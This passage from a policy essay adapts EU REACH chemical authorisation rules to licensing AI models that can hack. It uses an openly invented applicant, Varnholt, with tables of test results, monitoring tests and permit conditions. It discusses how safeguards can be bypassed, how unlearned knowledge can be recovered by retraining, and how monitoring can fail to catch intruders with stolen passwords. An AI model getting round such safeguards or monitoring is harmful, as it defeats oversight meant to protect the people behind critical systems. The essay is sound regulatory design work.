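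The best remedy is to set a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe, give each permit a share of it, and let no amount of benefit override it. Article 60(4) has no such ceiling. The word "may" lets the Commission refuse a use whose benefits exceed its risks, but a developer cannot design safeguards to meet an unstated limit. Critics can fairly object that the probability is just as hard to estimate under a ceiling, but the applicant then bears the uncertainty. A cost-benefit calculation tends to reduce a wide range of estimates to one middle figure, whereas under a ceiling the applicant must show that even the pessimistic end of the range is low enough.

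### Refusal can cause a catastrophe too

A serious problem with the strict approach is that a refusal may also cause deaths. A security firm without a hacking model may not find the flaw in a hospital's network before a criminal does, and the criminal may have a stolen copy or a foreign model. If rival developers catch up within months, as Epoch AI expected after Claude Mythos Preview, a long ban would mostly keep the tool from people who obey the law.

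REACH allows this argument, since Article 60(4) requires the Commission to consider the consequences of refusing. A ceiling should allow it too, by limiting the net change in the probability of catastrophe, so that a model that prevents more disasters than it causes would pass.

But the applicant should have to prove that the model would prevent disasters, as well as that it is safe. Counting the flaws a model has found is not enough, because other tools might have found them in time and most would never have led to a disaster. The argument for wider access is strongest when attackers already have the capability. If only one developer has it and keeps the weights secure, refusing wider access harms defenders much less, because they do not yet face attackers with the same tool.

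The essential-use criteria favour defenders more openly. The Commission's examples of public safety include cyber security, the police and the military, and defence equipment has its own category. Scientific research also qualifies. If a model that writes advertisements or entertains people were on the list, the criteria would exclude it even if the danger were small. They would admit an army's hacking model however dangerous it was. Hacking is among the capabilities regulators most want to control, and it is also one of the easiest to present as essential.

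### Varnholt's application under each test

All the figures for Varnholt are invented. We assume for now that no safer product would do the same job. In the calculation for its safety case, the yearly chance of criminal misuse was about 6 per cent if monitoring works and 45 per cent if it fails. An ordinary misuse costs €20 million, but one misuse in 100 becomes an attack on essential services that costs €20 billion. The average misuse therefore costs about €220 million, of which €200 million comes from these rare attacks.

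The authority caps the chance of the €20 billion attack at 1 in 1,000 a year, in place of a safe level. Varnholt has offered no evidence that its repairs prevent attacks on that scale, so the authority makes no deduction for the repairs.

The benefits depend on what the firms would do after a refusal. Varnholt says the firms' clients would be left with 1,500 serious flaws a year, at an average cost of €80,000 each, or €120 million in total. It adds €30 million for its own lost profit. The authority's economic committee thinks the firms would return to ordinary tools and find 1,000 of those flaws in time, and that other suppliers would earn the profit. It therefore puts the benefits at €40 million, the cost of the remaining 500 flaws.

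For the essential-use test, the authority looks at whom the firms protect. It finds that 25 work mainly for hospitals, power grids, water companies and communications networks, and the other 35 serve shops, game studios and advertisers.

| Test | If monitoring works | If monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year | Pass: about 1 in 1,700 | Fail: about 1 in 220 |
| Benefits against harm, with Varnholt's account of refusal | Pass: €150 million against €13 million | Pass: €150 million against €99 million |
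| Benefits against harm, with the committee's account | Pass: €40 million against €13 million | Fail: €40 million against €99 million |
| Essential use | 25 firms pass, 35 fail | 25 firms pass, 35 fail |

Varnholt has not yet shown that its monitoring would catch an intruder with a valid password. The applicant has the burden of proof, so the right-hand column applies. Varnholt fails the ceiling test, and the cost-benefit result depends on whose account of the effects of refusal the authority believes. The essential-use test allows 25 firms to have the model whether or not the monitoring works. Without effective monitoring, however, the chance of the largest attack would still be about 1 in 450 a year, more than twice the ceiling.

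The cost-benefit results also depend heavily on the assumption that one misuse in 100 becomes a catastrophe. If the true share is one in 1,000, the harm is at most €18 million and Varnholt passes on either account. If it is one in 20, the harm is at least €61 million and Varnholt fails on the committee's account even if monitoring works. The dossier contains no evidence about this share, so the authority should not let a favourable cost-benefit result override the ceiling.

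The essential-use test is more useful for deciding which firms to put first if the authority can safely approve only some of them. Cutting the number of firms reduces the benefits almost as fast as the harm, so a smaller permit improves the balance only if it keeps the clients for whom repairing a flaw prevents the most damage. Better evidence on monitoring would help Varnholt more. If it can show that monitoring stops nine out of ten intruders, including those with stolen passwords, it will fall below the ceiling, and its benefits will exceed the expected harm even on the committee's account.

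## Alternatives and substitution plans

On the socio-economic route, even a use with large benefits and small risks cannot be authorised if a suitable alternative exists. The calculations for Varnholt so far are based on the assumption that no safer product would do the same job. Under REACH the applicant must prove this, and one supplier of paint pigments lost its permission because it could not do so.

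### What counts as suitable

REACHReady's *Applying for an Authorisation* (2024) recommends that the analysis of alternatives be a robust and impartial assessment of the possible substitutes for each use, covering technical and economic feasibility, the reduction in risk, and how soon the applicant could switch.

The applicant also writes the list of requirements that an alternative has to meet. HSE's *Applications for authorisation AFA071-01* describes a British case in which an applicant wanted to keep using chromium trioxide on packaging. Its requirements included adhesion, resistance to the contents, suitability for food, high-volume production and recycling, and every alternative fell short. Most of these are hard to dispute, but the list also included brightness and overall appearance, and each extra requirement rules out more candidates.

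Article 60(5) requires the Commission to consider whether switching to an alternative would reduce the overall risk, and whether the alternative is feasible for the applicant. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) adds a test for the EU market as a whole. An alternative must be safer, and technically and economically feasible in the EU under ordinary conditions, not only in a laboratory. Suppliers must also be able to produce enough of it and sell it lawfully. It must be ready by the sunset date, or by the date of the decision if the applicant applied late.

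So the Commission judges suitability twice, for the market and for the applicant:

| Suitable alternative on the EU market? | Feasible for the applicant and its customers? | Result on the socio-economic route |
|---|---|---|
| No | Does not arise | Permission possible without a plan |
| Yes | Not yet | Permission possible only with a substitution plan |
| Yes | Yes | Refusal |

On the adequate control route an alternative does not block permission, but an applicant that finds one must still submit a plan.

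### The lead chromate case

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments used on bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction. DCC Maastricht, the EU representative of a foreign manufacturer, applied in November 2013 to supply both pigments for six uses, before their sunset date of 21 May 2015.

During the consultation, other paint makers and their customers gave detailed evidence that they already used safer pigments for the same purposes. SEAC nevertheless concluded that no suitable alternative existed. When the member states discussed the case, two of them and Norway reported that nobody on their territory used lead chromates in yellow road paint. One had banned it 20 years earlier. Twenty-three states voted for authorisation, three voted against and two abstained.

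The Commission authorised all six uses in September 2016, on the condition that customers used the pigments only where they needed the performance and nothing else could provide it. Customers also had to send ECHA information on alternatives by June 2017, with detailed proof that they needed the pigments. Sweden had voted against the authorisation, and it sued in November 2016.

The General Court annulled the authorisation on 7 March 2019. It considered that the condition amounted to telling customers to stop using the pigments whenever they found an alternative, so the Commission had granted permission before it finished checking whether alternatives existed. An official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the judgment as good for companies already developing safer products. Such companies lose the reward for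 their investment if competitors can get permission to keep selling the old substance.

The Commission appealed. It accepted that the applicant must prove the absence of alternatives, but argued that the General Court had set an impossible standard, because every scientific assessment leaves some uncertainty. It also argued that it was entitled to decide how much loss of performance was acceptable. It had decided that no loss was acceptable, and no alternative met that requirement.

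The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Commission's appeal in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). It held that an applicant does not have to prove with absolute certainty that no alternative exists. The Commission may grant permission when the remaining doubt is negligible, if it has examined enough reliable evidence in detail. But the Commission may not rely on unconfirmed assumptions, or grant permission first and collect the evidence on alternatives afterwards. The court also said that requiring alternatives to involve no loss of performance would be unlawful, because it would tend to prevent the replacement that REACH is meant to promote.

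The applicant therefore bears the risk of any doubt that is more than negligible. The judgment doesn't define negligible doubt, so the Commission still has some discretion in close cases.

The annulment alone would have let DCC Maastricht keep selling the pigments without the authorisation's annual limits of 2,100 and 900 tonnes, because the company had applied on time and would again have been an applicant awaiting a decision. The General Court had expected sales to stop. To prevent sales without those limits, the Court of Justice of the European Union kept the terms of the annulled authorisation in force until the Commission decided again.

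That decision came a year later, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022). Two of the six uses had already lapsed because the company had not applied to renew them. The Commission refused the other four, citing the paint makers' evidence and the experience of member states that had phased out the pigments decades earlier. Because the company had not proved that there were no alternatives, the Commission did not consider whether the benefits outweighed the risk. By then the company had been free to sell the pigments for these uses for almost seven years past the sunset date.

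### How substitution plans became a practical requirement

Before the 2019 judgment, the Commission had not asked whether alternatives were available on the market in general. Once it did, many applicants fell into the middle row of the table because a competitor somewhere in the EU had already switched to an alternative. They then needed a substitution plan, which commits them to specific steps towards an alternative by specific dates.

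The change also affected pending cases. In 2015, a group of chromium trioxide suppliers had applied to cover their customers' use of the chemical for chrome plating with a decorative character. The Commission asked them for a plan in February 2020, and they submitted Chemservice's *Substitution Plan* that September. They had evaluated 851 questionnaires from their customers. The suppliers asked most of these customers whether they could switch by June 2023, and only about a quarter to a third said they could.

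The suppliers concluded that they could not give an EU-wide date for ending the use. They estimated that most of the remaining customers needed at least six to seven years. They added up the time each customer expected to spend on research, customer approval, industrial installation and phase-out, then halved the total because the phases overlap. They thought the resulting estimate was probably too low.

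This is useful research but a weak plan, because it estimates when other companies might act without committing any of them to a date. The suppliers had good reasons to be vague. Safer plating based on trivalent chromium was technically mature, but it could take 10 to 300 per cent longer, and converting one large production line would cost €2–7 million in equipment alone. Many of the customers were small firms that plated parts for several industries. But any application that covers hundreds of factories will have this problem, because the supplier signs the plan and its customers have to carry it out.

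According to REACHReady, a plan should list each action, the reasons for it and who will carry it out, and include a timetable with milestones and a way to monitor progress. The Commission also expects applicants to explain what could cause delays and how they would respond.

Cromaplast, an Italian company that plates plastic car parts, came closer to this standard. It applied for two uses, etching the plastic to prepare it for plating and the plating itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 26.7.2024 partially granting an authorisation* (2024) cites signs that other companies had already adopted alternatives for etching, and says alternatives for plating were on sale in the EU. Cromaplast had shown that it could not yet accommodate the alternatives' drawbacks, such as weaker corrosion resistance and less consistent colour in plating. SEAC found the company's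 substitution plan credible overall, but thought the timetable for plating had "excessive safety margins" and supported seven years instead of the nine Cromaplast wanted.

For etching, the Commission turned Cromaplast's own forecasts into binding limits. The company must use at least 50 per cent less chromium trioxide than in 2021 by the end of 2029, and 53.71 per cent less by the end of 2032. An inspector can check these figures, which makes them far more useful than a promise to do research. But the limits still allow almost half the 2021 quantity eight months before the permission expires, although the Commission wants applicants to aim for a complete phase-out by the expiry date. They also measure only the quantity used, so Cromaplast could meet them by losing orders, without replacing any chromium trioxide.

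The European Commission found that alternatives existed but still concluded that Cromaplast had "discharged its burden of proof" on their absence. In practice, an applicant with a credible substitution plan can therefore meet the condition by proving that it cannot switch yet.

### Partial grants in 2026

In 2026 the Commission "partially" granted several more applications for chromium trioxide. Its notices in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, give only the outcome. OsmaPlast of Romania may etch and plate plastic for coffee machines and sanitary products. For the cosmetics sector, Qualipac Aurillac and R. Graindorge, both French, may etch polypropylene, and Société Française de Galvanoplastie may etch small plastic items. All these permissions run until 1 July 2030.

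As in Doureca's case, each notice only restates the two legal conditions, including the absence of a suitable alternative. The notices explain why the Commission granted part of the application, but not which part it refused or why. A company that had developed a safer process could not tell from these notices whether its process had affected the outcome.

The Commission can grant an authorisation only in part without having found an alternative for the uses it leaves out. In Cromaplast's case, it refused to cover interior car parts because the company had explained that it only plated exterior ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of XXX partially granting an authorisation* (2026), an April draft for two plating companies, covers only a fixed list of products. The companies had asked to plate printing cylinders, valves and "other industrial applications", which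 the Commission considered too broad.

Narrowing a permission in this way is still worthwhile, because it stops a company from using the permission for products whose alternatives nobody has examined. But the number of partial grants would be a poor measure of how often alternatives lead to refusal. An AI authority should publish what it refused and which alternative it relied on, leaving out attack details.

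### Three kinds of substitute for AI

Sometimes a less capable or narrower model is enough. A company that wants to summarise contracts, for example, does not need a model that can hack into a bank's systems. A developer can almost always show that its newest model does slightly better, but that would not be enough under the *Commission v Sweden* standard on performance. The developer would have to show that its customers could not cope with the difference by making a reasonable extra effort.

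An AI authority should judge such alternatives as of the date of its decision, not an earlier sunset date, because a suitable model may appear while it considers the application. It should also look at the whole market before the applicant's own circumstances. A developer with only one product can truthfully say it has nothing else to sell, but its customers may be able to buy a safer tool elsewhere.

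A developer can also keep the strong model and block its dangerous function. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Most customers lose little from this, because they seldom make such requests. But the dangerous capability is still in the strong model's weights, so anyone who steals them or gets past the safeguards can use it. In REACH terms, these safeguards are closer to an exposure control, such as a fume extractor, than to a safer chemical. They therefore belong mainly in the safety report, and count as substitution only for the requests that the weaker model handles.

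In security testing, clients pay for the dangerous ability itself. A client may not spend money on repairing a flaw until a tester has proved that an attacker could exploit it, and the most convincing proof is to exploit it. A model that refuses to exploit flaws is therefore not a substitute for this part of the work.

REACH counts alternative technologies as well as alternative substances. Sometimes a different technology could achieve the customer's underlying aim, which is software that criminals cannot break into. For example, programmers can rewrite old software in languages that prevent many common memory errors, which removes those flaws without anyone having to exploit them. A hospital with thousands of old programs could need many years to do this, so rewriting is a long-term item in a substitution plan and seldom a reason to refuse permission now.

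### Can a developer remove only the dangerous ability?

A true substitute for a blocked model would lack the dangerous ability but otherwise be just as good. One way to build it is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models strongly resisted learning the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

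The other approach, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. It is cheaper, but the knowledge may only be hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. This recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the models could not have worked out from the ones they were given. An authority should therefore test an "unlearned" model both as submitted and after some further training.

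Both studies concern knowledge, which limits what they show about hacking. Much of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts, which a filter can recognise and remove. Hacking relies more on general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will fail, running an experiment and trying again. Programmers need the same skills to fix programs. A developer could filter out published attack methods, but a strong model might rediscover them by practising on real software. Removing the underlying skills would probably prevent that, but it would also make the model much worse at ordinary programming.

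Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a model's ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit them do not always improve together. A developer might therefore train a model to find and repair flaws but not to exploit them. Such a model could still help criminals who can write the attack themselves, because they could use its list of unrepaired flaws.

### Varnholt's substitution plan

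Varnholt's dossier included tests of its weaker model, Varnholt 3, and two ordinary security scanners. All the figures here are invented.

| Tools | Flaws found in 400 programs | Programs exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt 4 | 240 | 148 |
| Varnholt 3 with both scanners | 204 | 22 |
| Both scanners alone | 160 | 0 |

Varnholt 3 is far below the threshold of 80 exploited programs, and when used with the scanners it finds 85 per cent as many flaws as Varnholt 4. Varnholt replies that its customers cannot accept a loss of 15 per cent. The authority rejects this argument for routine searches, because human testers could recheck the most important systems. It accepts that Varnholt 3 cannot replace Varnholt 4 for the hardest searches or for proving that a flaw is exploitable. Because a suitable alternative exists for part of the work, the authority asks for a substitution plan.

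Varnholt's first draft promises to "invest in safer models" and review progress after three years. It names no model, customer or test, so the authority returns it. The second version is more specific:

| Action | Who acts | Deadline after the decision | Milestone and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Varnholt 3 and scanners for routine searches | All 60 firms | 1 month | No routine searches on Varnholt 4; the authority samples the server logs |
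| Limit Varnholt 4 to ten specialist firms, which take difficult cases from the other 50 | Varnholt | 1 month | Accounts open at no more than ten firms |
| Train a model that repairs flaws but cannot exploit them | Varnholt | 9 months | Fewer than 80 programs exploited, even after a fixed amount of further training; an approved evaluator runs the test |
| Move repair work to that model | The ten firms | 12 months | No repair work on Varnholt 4 |
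| Retest whether weaker tools can handle the difficult cases | An approved evaluator | Every 6 months | Published result; Varnholt 4 stops doing any task that a weaker tool can do |

If the new repair model fails its test, the firms will use Varnholt 3 and human programmers for repairs, and will not get more time on Varnholt 4. The plan gives no date for moving the difficult work to a safer tool, because nobody knows when one will be able to do it. Having no date is acceptable if the authority says so openly and keeps testing.

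Varnholt can enforce its plan better than the chromium suppliers could have enforced theirs, because it runs the model on its own servers and can close accounts and see what each firm does. A firm might still label a routine search as difficult, so the authority reads a sample of the logs.

The milestones cover the number of firms as well as the number of jobs because fewer jobs do not necessarily mean less risk. A plating plant that uses half as much chromium trioxide will probably release less of it, but a thief who steals an account can misuse it even if its owner rarely logs in. With 60 firms, the chance that at least one loses control of an account in a year was about 45 per cent; with ten, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent. If one misuse in 100 becomes an attack on essential services, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 1 in 1,050 even if monitoring stops nobody,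 which is just within the authority's ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

With Varnholt 3 as the fallback, a refusal would leave 225 serious flaws unrepaired each year instead of 500, so the benefit of keeping Varnholt 4 falls from €40 million to at most €18 million. The expected harm from ten firms is about €21 million without effective monitoring and about €11 million if monitoring stops half the intruders. Varnholt would therefore still have to prove that its monitoring works, but stopping half of them could be enough, whereas its original application relied on stopping nine in ten.

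These results assume that each of the ten firms is as hard to rob as before, but criminals might try harder because those firms would hold the only accounts. If the chance of losing an account doubled to 2 per cent a year, the chance of the largest attack would rise to about 1 in 550, and Varnholt would exceed the ceiling again unless it could show that its monitoring catches intruders.

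## Time limits, conditions and renewal

Varnholt's substitution plan depends on repeated tests, which matter only if the authority can narrow or end the permission when the results are bad. Under Article 60(8) of the REACH regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), every authorisation has a time-limited review period, and the Commission sets its length case by case.

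Near the end of the authorisation period, the holder has to justify the use again. By then a safer alternative may be on sale, or the factory may have changed so much that the original exposure data no longer apply. If authorisations lasted indefinitely, the burden of proof would return to officials, who would have to discover such changes and show that they mattered.

### Four, seven or twelve years

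In 2013 RAC and SEAC agreed to recommend a "normal", "short" or "long" period and left the number of years for later, according to ECHA's *RAC and SEAC agree jointly on the main principle*. Baker (2014), in *Permission to carry on*, a guide for British companies, gave the likely lengths as four, seven or 12 years.

The normal review period is seven years. An applicant that wants longer has to explain why it would be unreasonable to apply again after seven. ECHA asks whether the investment cycle is longer than that, and whether alternatives are very expensive and likely to remain so. It also asks whether a suitable alternative is unlikely to appear within seven years, whether switching would require new legislation, and whether the remaining risk is low and the benefits high.

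Poor evidence can shorten the period, as it did for the PVC recyclers. Their four-year permission ran from February 2015, but the Commission did not grant it until June 2016. They had to request renewal by August 2017, which left 14 months to collect the missing measurements. An applicant can also lose time through an overcautious timetable, as Cromaplast did.

The European Commission does not always keep to the standard lengths. The authorisation it gave Doureca in February 2026 lasts a little over four years and ends on the same day as the partial authorisations for other chromium platers, although these companies make very different products. The Commission probably chose one date for the whole group, which is hard to reconcile with a case-by-case assessment.

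### One authorisation from grant to renewal

DOMO Caproleuna, a company in Leuna, Germany, uses trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that causes cancer, to purify caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. The table shows the history of the company's permission to use TCE, with dates from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 14.12.2023* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
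| 17 January 2017 | The Commission grants the first authorisation |
| 17 August 2021 | DOMO files its review report |
| 21 October 2021 | Last day for filing, 18 months before expiry |
| 7 December 2022 | The Commission receives the opinions of RAC and SEAC |
| 21 April 2023 | The first review period expires |
| 14 December 2023 | The Commission renews the authorisation |
| 30 June 2032 | The next review report is due |
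| 31 December 2033 | The second review period expires |

DOMO could lawfully keep using TCE during the eight months between expiry and renewal. Under Article 61(1), a holder that files its review report at least 18 months before expiry retains its authorisation until the Commission decides to amend or withdraw it. The authorisation therefore lapses on its expiry date only if the holder files late or not at all.

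A review report can be shorter than the original application, because the holder need not resubmit anything that has not changed. The holder must update the analysis of alternatives, and also the socio-economic analysis if it cannot show adequate control. ECHA expects a note on how the holder met each condition, its progress with substitution, any change in the number of sites, workers or tonnes, and any enforcement action.

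SEAC found that other companies in the EU already used benzene or toluene to extract caprolactam. The Commission rejected both as alternatives because they are also hazardous and might not reduce the overall risk by much. SEAC also found that the four solvents DOMO had shortlisted, including toluene, had major technical limitations for DOMO's process. The Commission gave DOMO ten more years, partly because of the time needed to find a replacement, DOMO's better safeguards and a "significant reduction" in the volume of TCE. The first period ended with a cleaner process but no substitute, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement DOMO would have made without a deadline.

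### Conditions during the permission

Under the renewed authorisation, DOMO must extend and seal its vent system. It also had until 14 December 2024 to finish a study of how to reduce leaks further, and must act on the findings. At least once a year, it must measure TCE in workplace air, in workers' bodies, and in its releases to air and wastewater. The workplace measurements must cover maintenance staff as well as operators. DOMO must sample the wastewater before it reaches the treatment plant, so that treatment cannot hide a release. Each year it uses these measurements to check its safeguards and improves them if necessary.

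The Commission set no numerical emission limit in this decision. Limits under other laws still apply, and so does the general duty in Article 60(10) to minimise exposure. That duty can require more than the listed conditions, but an inspector can enforce a numerical limit more easily.

Reporting is also weak. DOMO keeps its measurements and hands them over if the German authorities ask. Unless someone reopens the case earlier, the Commission may not see them until the next review report, which could arrive as late as June 2032. An AI authority should get monitoring results automatically, because a sudden rise in attempted misuse may need a response within hours.

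Customers that rely on a supplier's authorisation must follow the conditions of that authorisation. Article 66 requires them to notify ECHA within three months of the first delivery, and ECHA keeps a register that national authorities can consult. Suppliers must put the authorisation number on the label. Three months would be too late for an AI model that can hack, so a security firm should have to register before its first login.

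### How many holders come back

ECHA's totals often combine first applications with review reports, which companies file to renew an authorisation. Its *Annual Report 2025*, for example, counts 14 uses in a combined total of 12 new applications and review reports for that year. *Authorisation and Restrictions*, a presentation by an ECHA official (Doyle, 2025), separates the two by substance and shows that companies had filed review reports for 12 of the 32 substances with any applications. Neither source gives the share of authorisation holders who applied for renewal.

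The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) lists 13 first authorisations for TCE granted by March 2026. By then, five had led to a new or amended authorisation that gave the holder more time, four had expired without one, and four were due to run until April 2028. Holders of the four still running had until 21 October 2026 to file a timely review report.

Nine cases are too few to generalise from, and an expired permission does not prove that a company switched to an alternative. ENTEK, one of the four companies whose EU permission expired, obtained a British one for TCE in March 2024, according to Defra's *UK REACH authorisation for ENTEK International Limited, 12 March 2024* (2024).

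The five successful holders received new end dates between December 2030 and April 2035. A company that expects an extension like this has less reason to look for a substitute. But the record probably makes renewal look easier than it is, because holders that have found an alternative or expect a refusal do not apply.

Shorter periods give officials more chances to demand progress, but they also require more renewals. A use that continues for 12 years needs two renewals under four-year periods and none under a 12-year one. Each renewal adds to the committees' queue, and the holder spends money on dossiers that it could have spent on research. A long period lets a company recover the cost of better equipment, and in DOMO's case the Commission treated such improvements as a reason for more time. However, a firm with a safer process must then compete for a decade with a rival whose permission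 is secure. A long period with binding milestones, like Cromaplast's, is a reasonable compromise if the Commission acts when a holder misses one.

### Ending or changing a permission early

Article 61 lets the Commission review an authorisation at any time if changed circumstances affect the risk or the socio-economic impact, or if new information on substitutes appears. The Commission may amend or withdraw the authorisation if it would not have granted it under the new circumstances, or if a suitable alternative has become available. In the second case, it must require a substitution plan from a holder that has not yet supplied one. During the review, it may suspend the authorisation only if there is a serious and immediate risk. All these measures must be proportionate. The Commission must withdraw the authorisation if EU law on persistent organic pollutants later bans or restricts the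 use.

The Commission's list shows no suspension or withdrawal among the 13 TCE authorisations. One holder, the French company Roquette Frères, asked for an early review. It uses TCE to make beta-cyclodextrin from starch, partly for the pharmaceutical industry, and its authorisation ran until April 2028. It filed a review report in August 2020 because it had changed its process and planned to use more TCE. RAC had no exposure measurements for the higher volume. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 8.12.2023* (2023) approved the change, ordered yearly measurements and extended the authorisation to the end of 2031.

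Roquette waited 40 months for that decision. A developer updating a model would also lack data on how the new version behaves in real use, but could not wait 40 months for each update.

### A period for AI

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace, a developer would release more than 200 models during a normal seven-year REACH period. The pace may not last, but even a developer with one major release a year would replace its model several times before a seven-year permission expired.

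The argument from long investment cycles is therefore weak for a model, though it may be stronger for a secure data centre. REACH's deadline for renewal applications would not work either. In January 2024 the Commission renewed EURENCO's permission to use the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane for only about two years. To keep the permission beyond January 2026, EURENCO would have had to apply again by mid-July 2024, six months after the renewal.

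Twelve months seems a sensible first period for a hacking model. If rival models catch up within months, as Epoch AI expected after Claude Mythos Preview, the threat from attackers and the alternatives to the model will probably have changed by then. A six-month permission would follow these changes more closely, but the developer would have to start preparing its renewal almost at once, and customers might not train staff to use a tool they could soon lose. An authority can keep up with much of the change by retesting the model halfway through the year.

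Some changes need review before the scheduled date. A new version may have abilities or weaknesses that the old one lacked, so the permission should name the version tested. But if every update needed a full application, developers would delay security fixes. A shorter procedure could cover versions that prove no more dangerous in a retest.

An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when someone writes better software for planning attacks and running the model's commands. The developer may not notice, because its own product has not changed, which is another reason for scheduled retests. After a serious incident or the failure of a safeguard, the authority should stop access before investigating. The permission should list the events that trigger this, so that the holder knows the rules in advance, unlike Anthropic in June 2026.

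### Staged permission in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

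Staging lets a regulator collect evidence from real use while people can still catch most mistakes. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the state can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. If there are none among the first 500, that upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for skin treatments, since a doctor can usually correct a poor choice.

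These numbers would be much too small for Varnholt. In its trial, the model reached a system outside its target in four of 20,000 jobs, or one in 5,000. At that rate, 500 jobs would have only about a one in ten chance of including even one breach. Varnholt would need about 15,000 jobs without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 5,000. Even then, the jobs would reveal little about the risk from an attacker who looks for a weak point. An authority can borrow Utah's idea of loosening supervision in stages, but should make each step depend on tests of the safeguards as well as on the number of jobs.

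### What an authority can take back

Both Utah's pilot and REACH assume that the regulator can stop the activity later. A factory that loses its authorisation must stop using its solvent, and an inspector can check the tanks. For AI, this depends on who holds the weights:

| Form of access | What withdrawal can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | All further use, within hours | Flaws found and attack code written before withdrawal |
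| Copy on a customer's machine | Lawful use, and access to the copy if inspectors can seize the machine | Any secret copies |
| Published weights | Further publication by the developer | Every copy that others have downloaded |

In June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw its models within a day because it controlled access to them, but Meta could not have recalled LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

A review period for published weights would therefore be misleading. The authority should treat publication as permanent and ask whether the model would still be acceptable after other people had retrained it and connected it to better tools. An applicant could rarely prove that it would be if the model were above the hacking threshold. Hosted access is easier to justify on weaker evidence because the authority can correct some of its mistakes.

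### Varnholt's permission

Suppose Varnholt now supplies the missing evidence on its monitoring. Outside testers log in with valid passwords and try to misuse the model, and the monitoring stops 31 of 40 attempts. The authority grants a permission on the terms below, which are all invented, with months counted from the decision.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tested version of Varnholt 4, on Varnholt's servers, for the tasks that the substitution plan still allows |
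| Months 1 to 3 | Four specialist firms that took part in the trial; an approved evaluator checks the system owner's written consent before each job |
| From month 4 | Up to ten firms, if the monitoring passes its next test; the evaluator checks a weekly sample of jobs |
| Reporting | Test results within a week; any breach within 24 hours; server logs copied to the authority continuously |
| Duties of the firms | Register before the first login; report a lost password within an hour; keep Varnholt 3 ready as a fallback |
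| Review report | Due in month 9, with the test results for the new repair model |
| Expiry | Month 12, or month 15 if Varnholt files on time and the authority has not decided |

The permission also lists the events that change or end it early:

| Event | Immediate effect | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt finishes a new version | Firms cannot use it yet | If it exploits fewer than 180 of 400 programs and its safeguards are no weaker, the authority adds it within two weeks; otherwise Varnholt applies again |
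| New tools raise the current version to 180 or more | Firms may not connect those tools | The authority reassesses the risk within 30 days |
| An intruder gets into one firm's account | Varnholt closes all of that firm's accounts | An outside team checks the firm before it returns |
| A second firm loses an account within 12 months | All access stops | Varnholt submits a new risk estimate |
| The monitoring fails two tests in a row | All access stops | Varnholt repairs it and passes a new test |
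| Someone steals the weights | Varnholt alerts the authority at once | The authority decides within a week whether to narrow or widen access |

Varnholt 4 exploited 148 programs in its original test. A new version that was no better would reach 180 by chance on a fresh set of programs only about one time in a hundred. With a threshold below 180, more harmless updates would have to go back for a full application.

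The authority tests the monitoring every three months, and the monitoring passes if it stops at least 26 of 40 staged intrusions. The case for permission depends on the monitoring stopping at least half of real intrusions. Monitoring that stopped exactly half would pass a test about one time in 25. But monitoring that stopped 70 per cent would fail about one time in five, so the authority repeats a failed test within a week before it closes access.

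One stolen account among ten firms would be consistent with Varnholt's risk estimate of 1 per cent per firm a year. If that estimate is right, the chance of two or more firms losing an account in the same year is about 1 in 230, so a second case that year would be good evidence that the estimate is too low.

Theft of the weights is different because closing the firms' accounts would not take the model away from the thief. The firms might even need the model more, to find flaws before the thief does. The authority therefore decides how to respond after the theft rather than in advance.

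Automatic suspension gives Varnholt a reason to hide incidents, so the authority receives the logs directly. The final date in month 15 is also harsh, because Varnholt could lose its permission if officials are slow. REACH protects the holder in that situation, as it protected DOMO for eight months. For a hacking model, the authority should be under pressure to decide on time, and the firms can fall back on Varnholt 3 if it does not.

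## The queue: how a backlog turns a ban into permission

REACH sets deadlines for most of the steps between an application and a decision, but the Commission has usually missed its own. A company that applied on time can keep using the substance while it waits for a decision.

### The timetable and the real wait

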